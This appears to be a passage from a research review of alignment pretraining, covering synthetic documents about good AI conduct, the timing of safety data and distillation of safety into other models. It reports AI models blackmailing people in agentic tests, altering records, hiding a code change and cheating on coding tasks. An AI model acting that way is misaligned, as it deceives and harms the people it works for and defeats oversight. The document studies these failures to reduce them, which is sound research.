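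The researchers trained base models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of the values and character it wants Claude to have. They also used fictional stories that show AI systems behaving admirably and narrate each character's reasons, then gave the models a short round of ordinary chat training. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, so similarity between the training data and the test is a less likely explanation for the improvement than it was in the multiple-choice study. The success of fiction here contrasts with the poor results from Huckleberry Finn's companion, but the models and stories were too different to show why.

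The same study also makes a strong case for post-training by showing that explanations of why an action is right can work there too. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas and Claude gives a careful answer. Training on only 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three agentic tests from 22% to about 1%. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the reasoning. When the researchers omitted the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate fell only to 19%. This experiment started from a different model and used a wider set of tests, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the fall from 65% to 19%.

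Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 0% rate of misaligned behavior on the agentic misalignment tests. Anthropic changed much else in its training at the same time, so the result can't be attributed to the documents alone. A perfect score on these tests also doesn't guarantee good conduct elsewhere. In later simulations, Anthropic found AI agents altering records and hiding a code change.

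### Replications at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Korbak, the lead author of the 2023 comparison, also led OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), the main replication of the multiple-choice study. The team took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, and trained one copy on the good documents written for that study and another on the bad ones, using 340 million tokens for each. A third copy got neither set. The team then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar problems, without safety training.

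On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked as expected, though the differences were smaller than before. In chat tests, the model trained on good documents and the one trained on bad documents scored about the same on most measures. The first blackmailed less, but the second scored better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model with no added documents. The three models had similar average scores on agentic tests, such as one that checks whether a model cheats on an impossible coding task.

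OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make AI misconduct more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more easily later. If so, the moral of the documents matters less than the self-fulfilling hypothesis implies. The result applies to one set of documents, which describe individual choices rather than a whole character or set of values. OpenAI remains interested in other kinds.

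Google DeepMind had more success with documents closer to Anthropic's. Its *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) trained Gemini 3 Flash on synthetic blog posts, emails and forum threads about a Gemini with certain good traits. This improved behaviour on most of four safety tests. Combining the documents with example conversations often improved behaviour more than the conversations alone, though the conversations alone improved it on all four tests.

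Reaching this result took weeks of failed attempts, many of which badly damaged the model's general abilities. Early versions could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Repeated plots in the early documents also caused problems. In many, a character criticised Gemini and then realised that Gemini had been right, which the researchers think taught the model a muddled lesson.

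### When later training points elsewhere

Developers can't make every later training example agree with the documents. Baines and colleagues tested what happens when a few examples conflict with them, using an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One model trained on documents describing clerks who follow a charter of fair rules, and another trained on documents describing clerks who choose the cheapest crew. Both models then trained on 8,192 example decisions in which the fair choice was also the cheapest.

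When the fair choice and the cheapest choice later differed, the documents largely determined which one the model made. In a model with 110 billion parameters, charter documents led to the fair choice 90% of the time, and documents about profit led to the cheapest choice 92% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. After this change, the charter model made the fair choice only 13% of the time, despite having been trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents. Its answers still supported the charter when it was asked about it, so such questions would not have revealed the change.

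The documents were also a poor substitute for examples of each rule. When the example decisions covered only five of the charter's seven rules, charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%. In a 27-billion-parameter model, compliance rose only from 26% to 37%. The gains were even smaller when the documents described these two rules without showing anyone applying them.

A voyage charter is easier to abandon than a general dislike of blackmail, and most of these results come from a single training run. But Model Spec Midtraining showed a similar weakness. Replacing 2% of Qwen2.5's example conversations with ones that violated the spec raised misaligned behaviour from 6% to 31%. Without the documents it was 65%, so they still helped a good deal. At 20% bad examples, the model with the documents was as misaligned as one with no alignment training.

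Whether the effect survives reinforcement learning seems to depend on what the training rewards. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of the constitution documents lasted throughout, but they used tasks that reward harmless behaviour. OpenAI rewarded correct answers to technical problems, and little difference between good and bad documents remained outside the multiple-choice test. In the trading world, Baines and colleagues rewarded decisions that fitted either motive. For a model that answered without reasoning first, the charter documents then raised the share of fair choices by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 after supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of decisions. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their documents would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

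### Could a model see through the documents?

*Alignment pretraining could backfire* (2026) raises a more speculative objection. A capable model might recognise millions of synthetic articles as fabrications, conclude that its developers had tried to manipulate its view of the world, and come to distrust them. The post offers no experimental evidence for this. In the comments, one defender of the method replies that developers could tell the model that the documents are synthetic and what they are for, and doubts that this would make the documents less effective. The original poster supports the idea as an easy precaution.

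## Preferences from the start against correction afterwards

Documents about well-behaved AI systems worked almost as well when researchers added them at the very end of training as when they added them throughout. This may not hold for other kinds of feedback. A clean test would train two models on the same text with the same amount of feedback, given early to one and late to the other. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so the evidence for starting early comes from comparisons that differ in more than timing.

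### Switching to feedback partway through

Korbak and colleagues made the original comparison with the same 124-million-parameter models as in their main experiments. They took the MLE models at two checkpoints, after 50% and 90% of the 3.32 billion training tokens, and trained them on the remaining text with each of the five feedback objectives. The text came in the same order as in the full runs. They called this second phase fine-tuning and tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each task and objective.

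For personal information, the misalignment scores (detections per character) were:

| When feedback began | Tokens with feedback | Misalignment score |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| After 50% of training | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| After 90% of training | 0.33 billion | 0.0023 |

(The paper gives the last amount as 3.3 billion in one place. This looks like a slip for 330 million, the figure in its captions, since 3.3 billion is the whole dataset.)

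The paper calls early feedback two to three times as effective as the shorter fine-tuning, but these scores differ by a factor of only about 1.8. The researchers also found a significant gap on toxicity. On Python style, neither fine-tuned model matched the one trained with labels from the start, though the researchers don't claim as clear a gap there.

Results were similar under hostile prompts. On personal information, the attack needed ten rounds to make the model trained with feedback from the start behave as badly as a fine-tuned model did after one. Models trained with feedback throughout always did better than those given feedback only on the last 10% of the text, and usually better than those given it only on the last half.

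These comparisons don't isolate the effect of timing, because the models that got feedback early also got more of it, twice as much in one comparison and ten times as much in the other. Conditional training's scores kept improving throughout pretraining, so a model with more labelled text should do better regardless of when it gets the labels. Korbak and colleagues also conclude that alignment depends closely on the quantity of feedback. They could have isolated timing by training one model with labels only in the first half of pretraining and another with labels only in the second half.

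The experiment also favored late correction by giving it 10% or 50% of the training budget, when developers at the time typically spent between 0.1% and 1.6% on fine-tuning. The gap between training with preferences from the start and correcting afterwards widened as fine-tuning got shorter. However, ordinary post-training uses examples chosen or written for the purpose, which probably teach more per token than random web pages with labels.

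The comparison also leaves out RLHF, the standard method of correction. The researchers tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the method behind RLHF, but excluded it because the results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI had already used RLHF successfully on much larger models, so the poor results here may be due to the size of the models or to the settings. The experiment therefore shows that labels work better when used from the start than when added later, but it doesn't show that they work better than RLHF.

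### The Fresh Start Hypothesis

The researchers explained the gap with the Fresh Start Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns good behaviour more easily than it forgets bad behaviour. They said they had no strong evidence for it, only circumstantial support from studies showing that models retain much of their earlier training when they learn something new. They were also unsure whether models would still retain it when the new training actively pushes them to forget.

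Conditional training is an indirect test of the hypothesis because it doesn't require the model to forget anything. A model that first sees the labels late in training still has to predict insults after the bad token. It only has to learn which kind of text goes with which token, and 330 million tokens may be too few to learn this well. Filtering would be a more direct test because it does rely on the model forgetting.

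There is better evidence for elasticity, the tendency of models to revert towards their pretraining. But Ji and colleagues' theorem is about the relative sizes of the pretraining and post-training datasets. It suggests that a developer should use more feedback, which is easier in pretraining because there is so much text, but it does not show that the same amount of feedback works better if it comes first.

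### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

Sam and colleagues varied when models first saw the rewritten pages, refusals and moral essays used in SafeLM. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One model got this material from the beginning, others started getting it after 20% or 60% of training, and another never got it. The researchers ran the experiment both with and without the harmfulness tags that SafeBeam uses to steer a model's output.

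The best time to start depended on how the model generated its text. The table shows which start gave the lowest attack success rate.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| Attack text found by automated search | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

According to the paper's abstract, starting to train with preferences earlier is generally better. The results with SafeBeam fit this, except against attack text found by search. With ordinary sampling, however, starting at 0% of training was never clearly best. Even so, after fine-tuning on mathematics, an early start (0% or 20%) did better than a late one.

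Waiting did not make the models more capable. Sam and colleagues found little effect of timing on standard benchmarks, and the models with earlier starts did slightly better on average. They suspect that the synthetic text is easy to learn from. In the earlier experiments of Maini and colleagues, which used the same setup, the two extremes were almost level:

| Test | Safety data from the start | Safe pages only |
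|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 45.8% | 46.4% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.3% | 75.2% |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous pronouns) | 60.6% | 58.6% |
| Average of nine tests | 42.9% | 42.7% |

As in 2023, the models trained on unequal amounts of safety data. Those that started using the mixture with safety data at 0%, 20% and 60% of pretraining trained on it for 600, 480 and 240 billion tokens respectively. Sam and colleagues reply that timing must also matter, because safety did not rise steadily with the amount. This is a fair answer for ordinary sampling, where the model with the most safety data was not the safest, but it is less convincing for SafeBeam, where that model was the safest on three of the four tests. The reported margins of error cover repeated sampling from the same model, not repeated pretraining, so an unusually good or bad run could have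 produced the uneven pattern.

A more basic limitation is that none of these models had anything to unlearn, because before the safety data arrived they trained only on pages that the scorers considered safe. The study therefore shows how long a developer can wait before introducing harmful subjects in edited form, but not whether a model already trained on the unedited version is harder to correct. Even the latest start left 40% of pretraining for the safety data, far more than any normal post-training.

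Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model benefits from learning general language and facts first, and that safety data may otherwise teach it only shallow rules. For SafeBeam, they hypothesize that an early start gives the model more practice at connecting the tag with unsafe text. The first hypothesis seems to conflict with the Fresh Start Hypothesis, since it implies that safety data can be introduced too early.

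Maini and colleagues' comparison of early and late tags doesn't isolate timing either, because the late-tagged model also lacked SafeLM's other safety data.

### Copying SafeLM's safety into a finished model

If early training gives a model something that later training cannot, a finished model should be unable to acquire it. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tested this by using SafeLM as a teacher for models with ordinary pretraining. Their main student was SmolLM2-1.7B, which has the same size and design as SafeLM. The method, on-policy distillation, has three steps:

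1. The student gets a prompt from SafeLM's safety data and writes a reply of up to 256 tokens.
2. SafeLM reads the student's reply and computes its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards SafeLM's.

If $x$ is the prompt, $\hat y$ the student's reply, $\pi_\theta$ the student and $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ SafeLM, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;\hat y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{l} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<l})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<l})\big)\right]$$

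In practice, the researchers compared only the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position. They weighted this objective at 0.7 and ordinary post-training on conversations and safety examples at 0.3, so that the student would remain a useful assistant.

Suppose somebody asks how to get into a stranger's car, and the student has already written "You could". Say, for illustration, that the student gives "use" a probability of 0.7 as the next word and "call" 0.3, while SafeLM gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is about 1.03, and training reduces it by making "call" more likely. The student thus learns to recover from its own bad beginnings, which it rarely learns from ordinary example answers.

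All the models in the next table had the same post-training data. The table shows their average attack success rate (ASR) on four collections of harmful requests, before and after one pass of fine-tuning on school mathematics. General ability is the average score on four benchmarks.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2, safety post-training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
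| SmolLM2, SafeLM grading the student's replies | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| SmolLM2, learning from SafeLM's replies | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2, teacher with ordinary pretraining | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |

Distillation closed about two thirds of the gap between ordinary safety post-training and SafeLM, with no loss of general ability. It worked only when the student wrote the replies and the teacher had been through safety pretraining. With an ordinary teacher, the same procedure did slightly worse than post-training alone, so the extra prompts and computation can't explain the improvement.

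The result partly supports both approaches. SafeLM learned something in pretraining that ordinary safety post-training did not supply, but a model without such pretraining could acquire much of it later. Shang and colleagues do not report what happens when SmolLM2 trains further on SafeLM's safety data, which would show whether the teacher is necessary.

The method also worked on larger models from another family, though less well. Attack success after fine-tuning fell from 18.7% to 11.6% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 16.7% to 11.9% for Llama-3-8B. These models split text into tokens differently from SafeLM, so the researchers had to match groups of tokens that cover the same words. With a cruder method that paired tokens by position, attack success for Llama-3.2-3B was 23.6%, higher than with ordinary safety post-training.

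The advantage disappeared when the fine-tuning data contained enough harmful material. Shang and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful questions and answers, then tested the models on another 500 harmful questions. After fine-tuning on mathematics alone, the distilled SmolLM2 gave harmful replies to 21.4% of the test questions and the ordinary one to 38.4%. With 10% harmful data, the rates were 51.0% and 57.4%, and from 20% upwards the two models were about equally unsafe. SafeLM, the teacher model, had rates of 23.2% with 20% harmful data and 40.8% with 40%, so distillation had not transferred all of its resistance.

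SafeLM's attack success rate after fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems varied widely between studies. It was 0.8% in Shang and colleagues' study, 20.0% or 23.0% in the original study without SafeBeam (the paper gives both values), and 56.0% in Li, Tang and colleagues' study. Li, Tang and colleagues used different requests. The other two studies used the same four collections of requests and the same judge, but Shang and colleagues always took the most likely next token, while the SafeLM team sampled at random from the most likely ones. The fine-tuning settings may also have differed. Comparisons within a study are therefore safer than comparisons between studies.

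Shang and colleagues tried the same approach to make a model ignorant of dangerous biology. The teacher was a model from *Deep Ignorance* trained on filtered data, and the student was Zephyr-7B, an ordinary model that knew the subject. They compared the result with unlearning. The table shows accuracy on questions about dangerous biology, where lower is better, and average general ability.

| Model | Before fine-tuning on mathematics | After | General ability |
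|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered teacher | 24.6% | 25.2% | 42.2% |
| Zephyr with unlearning | 28.1% | 36.3% | 56.9% |
| Zephyr with distillation | 31.3% | 32.0% | 51.4% |

The distilled model initially lost less of the knowledge, but fine-tuning it on mathematics did not restore what it had lost. The test did not include fine-tuning on biology, which an attacker would use.

### Why SafeLM does badly on general tests

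SafeLM scores 27.4% on general ability, against 48.0% for the ordinary model. Shang and colleagues present the lower score as a likely result of safety pretraining and as one of the reasons for moving the safety into another model, but the two models also differed greatly in how much pretraining they had. The configuration in locuslab's *safelm-1.7b* sets a limit of 600 billion tokens, whereas Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025), in *SmolLM2*, report about 11 trillion for the ordinary model, roughly 18 times as many.

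Maini and colleagues' own baseline allows a fairer check, because they trained it on raw pages with the same setup as SafeLM. The table gives the baseline's scores on the four benchmarks that Shang and colleagues used.

| Model | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | WinoGrande | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, tested by Shang and colleagues | 49.6% | 45.8% | 31.8% | 64.9% | 48.0% |
| SafeLM, tested by Shang and colleagues | 26.6% | 21.1% | 5.3% | 56.7% | 27.4% |
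| Safety data, tested by Maini and colleagues | 28.8% | 20.0% | 4.7% | 60.6% | 28.5% |
| Raw pages, tested by Maini and colleagues | 27.4% | 18.8% | 7.0% | 57.5% | 27.7% |

With equal pretraining, the model with safety data did about as well as the one without, so nearly all of the 20-point gap must come from something else, most obviously the extra 10 trillion tokens and the choice of data. The two teams may have run the tests a little differently, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

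SmolLM2's progress during training suggests the same thing. Ben Allal and colleagues report an average mathematics score of only 3.2 after 6 trillion tokens, ten times as many as SafeLM was trained on in total. The score reached 22.1 by the end of training, after they had added better mathematics data, including a little text derived from GSM8K's training problems. By 8 trillion tokens, the model also scored above chance on the multiple-choice version of MMLU, which small models usually fail to do.

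The same imbalance affects the safety results. Ji and colleagues found that models with more pretraining lose their later alignment faster, so some of SmolLM2's fragility may come from its much longer pretraining rather than the lack of safety data. With equal pretraining, Maini and colleagues measured 20.0% or 23.0% for the safety data and 38.8% for raw pages. That is less than a twofold difference, whereas 14.2% is almost 18 times 0.8%. Comparisons between versions of SmolLM2 do not have this problem, because every version started from the same base model.

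The equal scores do not prove that safety data is harmless at full scale, because a model that is close to guessing on MMLU and CommonsenseQA cannot score much worse. Testing this would require training a model on 11 trillion tokens with the safety data included.

### Where Gemini's traits come from

Evidence from current commercial models suggests that a fairly late stage of training has a lot of influence. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), researchers gave the pretrained Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and compared them with the released versions, which had also been through reinforcement learning and other training.

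The two kinds of model behaved very similarly in tests covering ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless and harmful requests, cheating on a programming task, and 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The researchers concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits. They had not expected this, and they warn that it may not apply to other models or later versions of Gemini.

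The experiment does not show how much of the effect comes from each of the two stages. One commenter on Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* asked about this, and another suggested that Google's reinforcement learning might be poor at teaching safety. If so, the result is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning could do elsewhere.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) helps separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. The researchers studied three unwelcome traits in Gemini: blackmailing somebody in a contrived test, denying that the year is 2026, and expressing distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. They took 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data and collected answers from several other models. They then fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set of answers.

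When trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the new model still blackmailed people and doubted the date. When trained on the answers that OLMo's developers had used, it mostly did neither. The base model and the prompts were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the answers, and pretraining had not determined either trait. Distress depended more on the prompts than on the source of the answers. Pretraining seemed to contribute to it too, because Gemini showed more distress than OLMo after fine-tuning on the same data.

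The researchers could correct the traits at this stage by replacing answers, but not by deleting prompts. When they replaced Gemini's answers to the role-play prompts, about 5% of the total, with OLMo's, the blackmail stopped. When they removed those prompts instead, it continued. They found the same pattern with prompts that mentioned dates and Gemini's confusion about the year. It seems that the model must be trained on better answers or it will generalize from related examples, much as Maini and colleagues argued about models trained only on safe pages.

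These findings weaken the claim that a model's character is largely settled by the end of pretraining. A developer could add millions of documents about honourable AI systems to pretraining and then restore the model's tendency to blackmail by training it on a few hundred answers from the wrong teacher. But the researchers studied only three traits and did not test whether their corrections would survive later fine-tuning by a customer. Safety pretraining has shown its clearest benefit under that kind of fine-tuning.

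### What it costs to start early

Scoring is the most visible expense. Korbak and colleagues point out that developers can reduce it by compressing the scorer, but for a small language model it can still approach the cost of pretraining. Ben Allal and colleagues put pretraining one such model at around $10^{23}$ operations, or $250,000, for about two passes through 5.5 trillion tokens. Scoring those tokens once with a 7-billion-parameter model, the size Maini and colleagues used, would take about $7.7\times10^{22}$ operations, or roughly $190,000 at the same price per operation.

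A 137-million-parameter classifier like the other scorer in the SafeLM study would label the data for about $4,000, but alone it misses far more unsafe pages than the two scorers together. The developer of a small model therefore has to either pay more for labels or miss more unsafe pages.

Changing a preference takes more compute when it was trained in from the start, because developers have to repeat the pretraining run. They could instead override the old preference in post-training, but pretraining with preferences was meant to make that kind of correction unnecessary.

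Developers face this problem even when choosing ordinary training data. Ben Allal and colleagues considered several full runs too expensive even for SmolLM2, a small model, so they tested datasets in shorter runs and adjusted the mixture during the main run whenever the benchmarks showed a weakness. A developer could handle preferences the same way, using Maini and colleagues' tests for base models to measure safety before post-training. However, the developer would learn the most important result, how well the safety survives fine-tuning, only after several further steps.

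Researchers can also run fewer experiments when each one is slow. Sam and colleagues compared four schedules, each requiring about a week of pretraining. Google DeepMind's researchers worked with 10,000 examples at a time, so they could try five groups of prompts, most in four variations, and investigate surprising results.

One compromise is to work out the preferences with fine-tuning and move them into pretraining once they have stopped changing. Korbak and colleagues expected pretraining with feedback to reduce how much RLHF a model needs, not to replace it. Another compromise is distillation. A developer could pretrain one small model on safety data and use it to teach larger ones, although so far the benefit has shrunk in the transfer. However, fine-tuning is an imperfect guide to what will work in pretraining. Dropping examples from fine-tuning had almost no effect on Gemini's tendency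 to blackmail, while dropping a whole subject from pretraining kept the *Deep Ignorance* models from learning it.
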